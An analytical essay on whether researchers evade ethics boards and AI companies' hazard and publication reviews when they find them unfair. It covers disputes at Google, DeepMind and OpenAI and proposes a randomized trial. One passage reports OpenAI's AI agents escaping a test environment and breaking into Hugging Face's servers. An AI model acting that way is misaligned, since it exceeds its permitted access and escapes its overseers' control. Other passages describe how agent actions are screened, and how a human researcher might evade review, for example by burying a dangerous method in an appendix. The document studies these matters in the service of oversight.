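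Fair procedures seem to affect how legitimate people think an authority is. In *(In)justice in academia*, university students who experienced fairer procedures saw university authorities as more legitimate, and procedures predicted this better than outcomes such as grades did. The study measured attitudes and engagement with academic work, so it does not show that students who see the authorities as legitimate cheat less.

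### The boards' side

Klitzman interviewed chairs, administrators and members of US ethics boards for *The Ethics Police?* (2012), an article in Applied Clinical Trials. Many thought that they had little power, or that their power was justified, because they were only following regulations and answered to higher agencies. Klitzman agreed that researchers may "blame the messenger" for federal rules that the board did not write, but pointed out that boards have discretion in how they interpret those rules.

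Some researchers probably would resent any board that got in their way. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a national study from the 1970s that included interviews with more than 2,000 investigators. Boards that asked for more information or more changes tended to be less popular. But hostility to review itself was rare, since at least 96% of the researchers agreed that it had protected participants to some extent. Researchers also don't always judge boards more harshly than the boards' own staff do. In *Performance of IRBs in China*, researchers gave actual boards an average of 5.79 for procedural justice, and board employees gave them 5.71. Both groups rated an ideal board somewhat higher, at 6.23 and 6.34 respectively.

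Klitzman also warned that participants may lose protection if boards and researchers get along too comfortably. A study by Goldman and Katz (1982), also in the National Academies' summary, shows that boards can be too lenient. The researchers sent the same three proposals to 32 boards, and 22 took part. Each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form, yet a substantial number of boards approved the designs.

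But strictness does not always protect people. In the 1970s study, boards often demanded changes to consent forms, but the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. One of Wynn's respondents wanted to ask poor migrant women for spoken consent because they associated signing contracts with exploitation, but the board's chair insisted on signatures. A researcher who quietly ignored that kind of instruction might be trying to protect the participants, and a survey that only counts violations would not record that motive.

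Whether a strict board protects participants less than a lenient one depends on how many researchers it drives to evasion. Suppose that a lenient board removes 60% of the avoidable risk from each study it reviews and that 2% of researchers evade it. A strict board removes 70%, but 10% evade it. If evaded studies get no protection and are as risky as the rest, then

lenient board: 0.98 × 60% = 58.8% of the risk removed

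strict board: 0.90 × 70% = 63% of the risk removed

The strict board still does better, and would until about 16% of researchers evaded it. The threshold would be lower if the evaded studies were the most dangerous ones. These figures are invented, but they show that Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's paradox requires a good deal of evasion. They better support the pair's advice about respect, since a strict board that treated researchers well enough to keep evasion at 2% would remove 68.6% of the risk, more than either of the others.

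### Unfavorable decisions and unfair procedures

An unfavorable decision is one that goes against what the researcher wanted, while an unfair procedure is a bad way of reaching a decision, such as ignoring evidence or treating similar studies differently. In an example Koocher gave Relias Media from his own work, he wanted to ask seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. A physician on the board said one could not ask children such things, and other members began to have doubts. Koocher's team replied that researchers elsewhere had used the test with hundreds of children without ill effects, and the board let the study go ahead. If the board had considered this evidence and still refused, the decision would have been unfavorable, but Koocher would have had much less reason to call the procedure unfair.

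In a survey, the effect of feeling unfairly treated can easily be confused with the effect of being refused, because people who get bad news are more likely to think the procedure was unfair. Suppose, as an invented example, that a board approves 4,000 researchers' studies and refuses 1,000. Of the approved researchers, 2% break the board's rules and 10% feel unfairly treated. Of the refused researchers, 20% break the rules and 60% feel unfairly treated. Within each group, researchers are equally likely to break the rules whether or not they think the board is fair.

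| | Feel unfairly treated | Feel fairly treated |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8 of 400 break the rules (2%) | 72 of 3,600 (2%) |
| Refused | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Everyone | 128 of 1,000 (12.8%) | 152 of 4,000 (3.8%) |

A survey with only the bottom row's data would find that aggrieved researchers break the rules more than three times as often as others. The other two rows each compare researchers who received the same decision, and they show that fairness makes no difference. A survey of researchers and their boards would therefore have to record what each board decided and how much the researcher lost by it, because a refusal that ends a three-year project creates more temptation to break the rules than a request to reword a consent form.

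Studies could also measure a board's procedure without relying on the researcher's opinion. Someone with access to the board's files could check whether it gave reasons, heard the researcher and offered an appeal. Sending the same proposal to several boards, as Goldman and Katz did, would test consistency. Perceptions would still matter because a researcher who wrongly believes that a board is biased may be just as tempted to deceive it. Comparing the two measures would show whether the boards that researchers complain about actually behave worse.

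Researchers often lack the information to tell an unfavorable decision from an unfair one. Spellecy and May accept that boards will sometimes differ because of state laws or local policies, but object to decisions that seem arbitrary and that nobody explains. Without an explanation, a researcher can't tell which kind of decision it was. Keith-Spiegel had heard of a board that announced refusals on a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved". Boards also tend to work out of sight. Staff of a National Academies panel examined the websites of 47 US research universities in 2002 and 2003. Only 15% of the universities said that investigators could attend the meeting about their study, and 72% mentioned no way to meet the board. According to Klitzman, boards keep their minutes private, and researchers have no established system of appeal to an independent body. He suggested creating an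 appeal system and having boards publish anonymized examples of the concerns they raise. With such examples, the psychologist whose drug study was refused might have learned that her colleague's study passed because it had parental consent.

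## Hazard review in AI companies and researchers' responses to it

AI companies that review their researchers' papers also have trade secrets and reputations to protect, so a single review can serve purposes unrelated to danger. Since 2020, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have objected to their employers' control over what they publish or share. Few of the best-known disputes were about hazards, and the researchers mostly responded publicly.

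### Three reasons to hold back a paper

If a researcher finds a prompt that gets her company's chatbot to explain how to make a toxin and writes a paper about it, a hazard reviewer would want the prompt removed. A reviewer protecting trade secrets would object to the paragraph on how the company trained the chatbot. A reviewer worried about the company's reputation would prefer a gentler conclusion, or that the paper not be published.

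A company's requests can therefore hint at its purpose. A six-month delay protects a trade secret fairly well, since the advantage fades anyway, but it reduces hazard only if somebody uses the time to fix the chatbot. Removing the company's name from the paper protects its reputation but doesn't reduce the hazard from the toxin.

Hazard review often serves both safety and the company's reputation, because the same wording can be both dangerous and embarrassing. If the company cites safety but the researcher suspects it wants to avoid embarrassment, she has a grievance about procedure, since Leventhal's criteria require that reviewers have no stake in the outcome. Her suspicion may be wrong, but she cannot find out without a specific explanation.

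Companies sometimes give several reasons at once for withholding material. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the public version of a longer internal document on preventing the misuse of its models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to an opening note, the internal version has more detail on proprietary information, matters that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. All three are sensible things to withhold, but readers can't tell from the note which of them accounts for any particular omission.

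### What companies disclose about review

The companies' own documents describe checks on models and products. Google (2026) says that AI launches must pass expert reviews based on its AI Principles. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 covers publishing and redacting the company's risk reports and choosing outside reviewers for them.

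A risk report is the company's own statement about its models, and a launch review determines whether a product is released. Whether an employee may publish a paper is a separate decision. Anthropic states in its list of voluntary commitments that it shares "some" of its research findings on risk through two team blogs. Someone must choose which findings to share, and a researcher whose findings stay internal would want to know who made that choice and why.

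The more specific accounts of how papers are reviewed come from journalists and from employees in a dispute. The table shows two sets of rules as they reported them. The 2020 details come from Dave and Dastin, two Reuters reporters, and from Vice. The 2025 details come from summaries of a Financial Times report, including *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

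| | Google, 2020 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The usual reviewers; legal, policy and public relations teams advise on sensitive topics; senior managers sometimes step in late | Several people must approve |
| Grounds | Trade secrets; ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal issues | Mainly competitive advantage and the reputation of Google's models |
| Time | Two weeks' notice | A six-month embargo on some papers |
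| Appeal | Not known | Not known |

The last row is important for predicting evasion, because a researcher who thinks an appeal isn't worth making has one less reason to respond openly.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three employees told Dave and Dastin that Google's extra review began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics. Insurance Journal's reprint of the Reuters story, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), mentions face analysis, sentiment analysis and the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation among these topics. VOA Learning English lists others, including the oil industry, China, Israel, religion, location data, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

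Google's list looks more like a list of subjects that might get the company into trouble than a list of hazards, though some of the topics do involve hazard. A paper on inferring people's politics from their faces could help a government persecute them, and an internal web page listed "ethical" issues as one reason for the policy. But the list also includes the oil industry, and lawyers and publicists aren't the obvious people to judge whether a method could help someone cause harm.

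In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers who wrote a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the challenges. Changing a paper's tone would not remove any dangerous method it described. Google declined to comment on the Reuters story.

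### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

The best-known conflict over publication at an AI company came later that year. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, had written a paper with colleagues and outside researchers on the risks of large language models, including racial bias. Vice reported that Gebru submitted it for internal review on October 7 and Google approved it the next day. Executives later told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names, according to a post by a group of Google employees cited by Information Age.

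Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, objected that teams were supposed to allow two weeks for review and that the paper fell short of Google's standard because it overlooked important studies, including work on reducing the problems it described. Fortune (2020) also reports Gebru's reply that the review process was opaque and irregular. In an email quoted by Data Center Dynamics, she complained that a privileged person could block a paper "with zero conversation".

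The employees had a good reply to Dean's point about timing, since data on internal reviews showed that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. If Google enforced the two-week rule only for this paper, it failed Leventhal's test of consistency. The data do not address Dean's other objection, that the paper was not good enough. Both sides may be right about feedback. Dean wrote that the authors had received some, and the employees' post complained that leadership had put none in writing.

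Gebru told Google that she would not retract the paper without more discussion, and that she would resign at a suitable time if Google refused. Google replied that it could not meet her conditions and accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Although the paper was about dangers, neither of Dean's objections was that publishing it would help somebody do harm. The option of removing the Google employees' names also suggests that harm was not the concern. A hazard review could not have accepted that option, because one coauthor, Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington and the arguments could still have appeared in public.

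Gebru and her supporters responded openly. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by December 4, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. Outside computer scientists then began refusing to review Google's conference papers until the company changed its position (VentureBeat, 2020). If Gebru's paper did break the two-week rule, the reviewers could see that it had, so this was not evasion either.

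### Stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important generative AI papers and was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad.

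DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and pointed out that it still published hundreds of papers a year. According to Berkowitz's blog post on the report, DeepMind also argued that the new rules save researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they can publish. Early notice improves procedural fairness, since a scientist who learns of a ban before starting loses much less than one who learns of it after a year's work.

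The stated and reported motives were mostly commercial. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some publications about vulnerabilities in other companies' AI systems because it did not want to appear hostile. A hazard reviewer might well have held these papers back too, at least until the other companies had fixed the vulnerabilities. A researcher who heard only that the paper was "too sensitive" could not have known whether the reason was hazard or a wish not to appear hostile.

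An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer". This complaint is about the outcome, and it would hold even if the procedure were fair. According to ITdaily, the restrictions led some people to leave.

It is hard to say how many researchers left because of the tighter publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the new rules. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave other reasons, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own stock in companies that had not yet gone public.

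Where people went after leaving also suggests that publication was not the main issue. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These companies also have commercial models to protect, so they are a surprising choice for someone who mainly wants to publish freely.

### OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four anonymous sources told Wired that this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according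 to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI disagreed. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that the company said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. OpenAI also said its economists still published rigorous work. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

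This dispute was about bias, not hazard review. A forecast that AI will eliminate many jobs may embarrass the company that makes the AI, but it doesn't give anyone the means to cause harm. If Cunningham's complaint was correct, the company's stake in the results influenced which findings it released.

### The 2026 firings at OpenAI

Only one of the disputes involves researchers accused of improper conduct resembling evasion. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

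Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said that OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details.

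Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept managers informed. They also write that Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, asked for the access to end, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes.

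OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement on October 9, it called the policies "clear" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In an internal memo, the company denied that it fires people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

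Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules were at the time. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. If the rules were still changing, even a conscientious researcher could have broken one by mistake, which would not be evasion. If OpenAI is right that the policies were clear and the violations repeated, the case is more serious, but it is still about handling information. OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of disguising a paper or misleading a reviewer.

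The case also shows that a grievance can follow an alleged offense. According to the letter, OpenAI gave no clear reasons for the firing and never raised one of the rumored allegations with the researchers, so they had no chance to answer it. These are strong complaints about procedure, but they concern the firing, which came after any violations.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was trying to keep details of how AI agents broke into a company from attackers or details of a new model from competitors. Balesni said that OpenAI implied on his exit call that he had leaked intellectual property, which suggests it was protecting its secrets. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI agreed with their recommendations in its memo.

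### A public letter and a resignation

Two other events of 2026 often come up in discussions of dissent at AI companies, though neither was a dispute about reviewing research. "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them came from OpenAI.

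Signing the letter was a fairly safe way to speak up, because the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and the company issued a statement supporting pacing (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). So although the letter is a good example of an open response, it is a poor guide to what researchers do when their employer opposes them.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He also argued that OpenAI's habit of fixing problems as it finds them "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI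 replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Researchers who evade a hazard review usually think it is too strict, whereas Robinson thought OpenAI's checks were too weak.

### Open and covert responses compared

| Case | Was hazard the reason for the restriction? | Known responses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020 | In part, alongside legal and reputational concerns | Anonymous complaints to reporters |
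| Gebru's paper, 2020 | No; Google cited quality and late submission | Complaint, threat to resign, protest letter, refusal to review Google's papers |
| DeepMind's publication rules, 2025 | Mostly no; the reported reasons were competition and reputation | Anonymous complaints to reporters, resignations |
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | No | Farewell message, resignations, anonymous complaints to reporters |
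| OpenAI firings, 2026 | Unclear | Public letter; OpenAI alleges earlier violations, which the researchers deny |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | No restriction on research involved | Public letter |
| Robinson's departure, 2026 | No restriction on research involved | Resignation, public essay |

None of these cases includes an established instance of a researcher covertly evading review, for example by giving a paper a harmless title to keep it off the list of sensitive topics or by passing a blocked result to a friend at a university. They do include a lot of covert complaint by employees who described internal rules anonymously to Reuters, the Financial Times and Wired, some of whom may have broken confidentiality agreements. This differs from evasion because talking to a reporter about a review does not get a paper past it.

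### Why the press finds mostly open responses

People who write an open letter want reporters to read it, but a researcher who has slipped a paper past a reviewer wants nobody to know, and has more to lose by talking than an anonymous critic does. A company that discovers the evasion also has reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would reveal that its review had failed and might draw attention to the information it wanted to protect.

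Suppose that 200 researchers resent a review. Twenty protest or resign, 20 evade it, and 160 grumble but comply. If reporters learn of half the protests and resignations but only one in 20 of the evasions, they will know of ten researchers who protested or resigned and one who evaded the review. A reader would conclude that protesting or resigning is ten times as common as evasion, when the two groups are the same size. The reader would also hear nothing about the 160 who complied, the largest group.

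Reporters also miss many of the quieter open responses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the company's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of highly capable AI remained. He attributed the exits to people "individually giving up", not to a coordinated effort.

### Direct evidence on AI researchers

The sources on these disputes cannot show whether unfair review leads AI researchers to evade it, because none of them measures both perceived fairness and compliance in the same people. The figure of 41% late approvals at Google roughly measures compliance with a review rule, but it does not include those authors' opinions of the rule. Scientists told the Financial Times what they thought of DeepMind's restrictions, but the coverage does not establish whether they obeyed them. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies through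 public information, which can show that somebody left but not whether that person had felt unfairly treated or had broken a rule first.

A useful survey would ask separately about reviews for hazard, secrecy and reputation, since a researcher might respect hazard review and despise reputation review. As with ethics boards, it would also have to record what the reviewers decided. Compliance would be easier to check than in many university studies, because a company could compare the approved version of a paper with the published one, though this would miss work that never reached the reviewers. An outside organization would have to ask the fairness questions, because few employees who were evading their company's safety review would tell the company that they distrust the review.

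## Whether the surveys predict evasion of AI hazard review

Any prediction about whether AI researchers will evade a hazard review they consider unfair has to rest on studies of other people. Written out as an argument, the prediction has four premises:

1. Feeling unfairly treated causes scientists to misbehave more.
2. Unfair review has this effect, and not only unfair rewards.
3. The effect also occurs among researchers who work for companies.
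4. The extra misbehavior includes covertly evading a safety check.

Therefore, AI researchers who consider a hazard review unfair are more likely to evade it than they would be if they considered it fair.

The surveys support this conclusion only if all four premises hold. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The premises probably aren't independent, since a motive that is strong in one setting is likely to be strong in others, so the right figure would be somewhat higher. The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails. Unfair hazard review might lead AI researchers to evade it even if no biologist ever falsified anything because of an unfair grant panel.

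### Cause and effect

The premise that unfairness causes rule-breaking has moderate support, mostly from experiments such as Greenberg's factory study. For scientists, the evidence is a correlation that has several rival explanations and was small in the Dutch national survey. Unfairness very probably makes some people break some rules, but nobody knows how much of scientists' misbehavior it accounts for.

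### From unfair rewards to unfair review

*Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors* linked misbehavior to unfair procedures as well as unfair rewards. These were the procedures of science in general, whereas the main result Martinson and colleagues later reported concerned the workplace.

Research on why employees obey rules provides some of the missing evidence. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) compares watching employees and punishing offenders with relying on their belief that the company's rules are legitimate and match their own morals. Tyler and Blader tested both strategies on corporate bankers and on a large, varied sample of American employees. Beliefs about legitimacy and morality influenced rule-following more than sanctions did, and those beliefs depended mainly on how fair employees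 thought the company's procedures were. Incentives explained only around 10% of the variance in employees' behavior.

These studies relied mainly on questionnaires, so they have many of the same weaknesses as the surveys of scientists. They still suggest that a procedure can affect compliance without any change in pay, but procedures do not necessarily matter more than rewards. An older meta-analysis that Fernández-del-Río and colleagues cite found that counterproductive behavior had a correlation of −0.28 with fair outcomes and −0.22 with fair procedures.

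The effect of fair treatment may depend on direct contact with the reviewer. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy* tested whether fair treatment by regulators predicts how companies comply with environmental law. In a conference summary of what appears to be the same research, fairness and legitimacy mattered only in situations involving direct contact with the authorities. Hazard review involves such contact, because a reviewer reads a researcher's paper and tells her what to remove. Overall, the premise has moderate support for workplace rules in general and weak support for the review of research.

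### From universities to companies

Almost everyone in the surveys of scientists worked at a university. Brooker and Allum's survey included researchers in industry, but it didn't measure how fairly their employers treated them.

If anything, the workplace studies suggest a larger effect in companies, since they found a stronger link between perceived fairness and misbehavior than the Dutch survey of researchers did. But ordinary workplace misbehavior, such as taking long lunches, is weak evidence of how AI researchers would behave, and the people in those studies mostly had no papers to publish. The premise has moderate support for employees in general but hardly any direct support for company researchers.

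### From misbehavior to evading a safety check

This is the weakest link. The best examples of evasion are the stories that Keith-Spiegel tells in *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, and each has a plausible counterpart in an AI company:

- One investigator collected research data as ordinary homework, then asked her ethics board for permission to use data that already existed. An AI researcher could run a hazardous experiment as routine product testing and later ask to publish the results.
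- Another submitted elaborate proposals that he knew would bore the board, and left out or distorted whatever it might object to. A researcher could bury a dangerous method in a 90-page appendix.
- A third simply never applied, and risked somebody noticing when the work appeared in print. A researcher could post code without telling anyone.

Researchers could easily use the same methods to evade AI hazard review, but it is less clear that they would have the same motive. Keith-Spiegel thought the more extreme kinds of circumvention were probably less common among biomedical researchers, whose studies carry more risk to participants and who are more likely to get caught. Both conditions may also apply to AI hazards.

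Tyler's research measures "voluntary deference", which means following rules even when nobody would find out about a violation. This is close to the absence of covert evasion, and Tyler reports that employees' ethical judgments strongly influence it. A fair procedure could therefore matter most where the company cannot see what researchers do. But the research covered ordinary workplace rules, and an employee can break a rule about expenses, for example, without believing that a safety reviewer is wrong about a danger to strangers.

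In hazard review, too, a researcher can hold one of Tyler's two beliefs without the other. She may accept that her company is entitled to review papers and still think its idea of a hazard is silly. Better procedures would strengthen her belief that the review is legitimate, but only evidence about the hazard is likely to convince her that the rule is right.

### How the settings differ

Six differences between universities and AI companies could affect whether the surveys predict evasion of AI hazard review. The last column is inference, since nobody has compared evasion in the two settings.

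| | University researcher facing an ethics board | Company researcher facing a hazard review | Likely effect on evasion at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and access | Keeps her own data; the board rarely detects deceit | Uses the company's computers, which can log what she copies | Less for files, little change for ideas |
| Sanctions | The university may suspend the study or, in serious cases, discipline her | The company may dismiss her quickly or sue her | Less |
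| Pay and shares | Salary depends little on any one decision | High pay, often with shares in the company | Less if she wants to keep her shares; more if she feels underpaid beside colleagues |
| Ease of leaving | Few permanent posts elsewhere | Rival companies recruit heavily | Less |
| Authorship | One investigator often deals with the board | Large teams write many papers | Less if any colleague might object; more if they share a grievance |
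| Belief in the hazard | The people at risk are her own participants | The harm depends on what strangers might do later | More among researchers who doubt it |

Monitoring can discourage rule-breaking, but it can also encourage it. In Tyler and Blader's varied sample, employees who expected their supervisors to notice violations broke fewer rules. Tyler warns, however, that surveillance conveys distrust and encourages people to hide what they do. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, describe a "paradoxical effect" of monitoring on employee deviance. If a company suspects evasion and watches its researchers more closely, it could make evasion harder but also make them more willing to try it.

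Access controls also protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, much better than they protect methods. A company can restrict who copies the weights, but it can't stop a researcher from describing a method to a friend, and the method is often what makes a paper dangerous.

### The case for a stronger effect

The effect of unfairness could be larger among AI researchers than among the scientists surveyed if many AI researchers doubt the hazard and distrust the reviewers. Such a researcher thinks evading review harms no one, so the usual moral objection has little force for her. She may even think publishing helps people, for example by showing them how to defend against an attack. Publishing also helps her career, whereas a scientist who keeps sloppy records out of resentment saves only a little time.

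A researcher has reason to distrust the grounds for withholding her work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Speeding up rivals is a hazard for a company that worries about how fast AI is advancing, but any company with competitors would want to prevent it, so a researcher given this reason for a refusal might well suspect a commercial motive.

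Secrecy can also limit how well a reviewer can explain a refusal. METR adds that some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. Hazard reviewers will usually find explaining easier, because the author already knows what is in her paper. But if the paper is dangerous only in combination with another team's unpublished result, they may have to refuse without saying why, which an ethics board rarely has to do.

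### The case for a weaker effect

Perceived harm deters people from misbehavior. In the vignette study of biologists, ratings of harm and wrongness predicted what the biologists said they would do, but perceived fairness did not. A researcher who believes her paper could help somebody make a toxin has a reason to leave out the recipe even if the reviewer was rude. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they take such dangers seriously, so researchers who doubt the dangers may be rare among those whose papers carry the most risk.

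Aggrieved researchers can also leave, and a researcher with several job offers has less need to cheat than a postdoc who depends on one supervisor. People who resented publication rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI resigned, complained to reporters or signed letters, although the press would have missed most cases of successful evasion.

Resigning ends the bad treatment, but it doesn't publish the paper, which may still belong to the company. Someone who cares mainly about the paper therefore gains more by evading review. A researcher who resigns may also take the idea to an employer with a laxer review and redo the work there, which would release the hazard without deceiving anyone.

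These two cases mostly involve different people. The average effect is probably modest, since most researchers either accept that hazards exist or have safe ways to object. A small group who think the hazard is imaginary and the reviewers are dishonest could react much more strongly, but this would barely show up in a survey average. That group matters more for hazard review than for an ordinary workplace rule, because one published recipe can be enough to cause harm.

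### A worked hypothetical

Suppose that 7.6% of researchers would evade a fair hazard review. This rough starting point is the share of NIH-funded scientists in the 2002 survey who admitted circumventing minor human-subject requirements. Suppose also that unfair review multiplies each researcher's odds of evading by 1.5, although no study has estimated this effect for any kind of review.

odds under fair review = 0.076 / 0.924 = 0.082

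odds under unfair review = 1.5 × 0.082 = 0.123

share who evade an unfair review = 0.123 / 1.123 = 11%

Now take a company with 20 researchers who decide independently. The chance that at least one of them evades is 1 minus the chance that all 20 comply:

fair review: 1 − 0.924²⁰ = 79%

unfair review: 1 − 0.89²⁰ = 90%

Fair treatment lowers the expected number of evasions here from 2.2 to 1.5, a worthwhile reduction of almost a third. But the company would probably still have at least one evader, so it could not rely on fair treatment to keep a hazard secret.

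The starting figure could be much too high or much too low. In the same survey, the rate of ignoring major human-subject rules was only 0.3%, while the rate for minor ones could be about 15% among scientists who study people. The odds multiplier is equally uncertain. The Dutch survey suggests about 1.1 for each standard deviation of perceived unfairness, while 3 would be a very large effect. The table gives the chance of at least one evasion among the 20.

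| Share who evade a fair review | Fair review | Unfair, odds × 1.1 | Unfair, odds × 1.5 | Unfair, odds × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| 7.6% | 79% | 82% | 90% | 99% |
| 15% | 96% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The starting share affects the result much more than the multiplier does. The chance of any evasion falls below 10% only if the share of researchers who would evade is about 0.5% or lower. Getting there from 7.6% means cutting the odds roughly sixteenfold, and none of the research on fairness suggests that more courteous treatment or an appeal could do that. Fairness makes the biggest relative difference in the top row, where something else already keeps evasion rare.

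Team authorship could reduce the risk of evasion. Suppose the company's 20 researchers work in ten pairs, and a pair can evade review only if both members are willing. If their decisions are independent, the share of pairs who evade a fair review is 0.076², or about 0.6%, and the chance of at least one evasion drops from 79% to 6%. Under unfair review, it is 11%. Needing a willing partner therefore reduces the risk far more than fair review does, although unfairness nearly doubles the remaining risk when researchers work in pairs.

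Independence is the most doubtful assumption in that calculation. Two coauthors received the same curt refusal and have probably complained about it to each other. If the members of each pair were either both willing to evade review or both unwilling, the chance of at least one evasion among the ten pairs would be 55% under fair review and 69% under unfair review.

Evading review also does not necessarily cause harm, because most of the papers that a cautious review stops may be harmless. A researcher who gets one of those past review breaks a rule without endangering anybody. The hypothetical measures only how well review prevents evasion and does not measure the damage when review fails.

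### AI systems that do research

These figures count only people. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of that work. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

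Surveys of human scientists do not describe these agents. The questionnaires cover salary, promotion and respect from superiors, and an agent's answers may not relate to its conduct as a person's do. Agents are also controlled differently. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, which no company does with its human researchers. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore treats the oversight of agents as a separate thing to measure.

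### A study that would test the prediction

A direct test would take researchers whose papers a hazard review has restricted and change, at random, how the company treats them. Reviewers at several companies would first decide each case and record the decision. A computer would then assign the research team to one of four groups:

| | No appeal | Appeal to someone outside the original review |
|---|---|---|
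| Usual short notice | Group A | Group B |
| Written reasons | Group C | Group D |

Assigning whole teams rather than individuals to each group would stop coauthors from comparing different letters about the same paper. The four-group design also uses every participant in two comparisons. Comparing groups C and D with A and B shows the effect of written reasons, and comparing B and D with A and C shows the effect of an appeal.

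Reviewers should write out their reasons in every case, even when the researcher receives only the short notice. Keith-Spiegel points out that writing a justification can help reviewers notice their own bias. If they wrote reasons for only half the cases, they might decide those cases better, and the trial's results would mix the effect of better decisions with the effect of better explanations. Researchers in groups A and B could read the reviewers' reasons when the trial ends.

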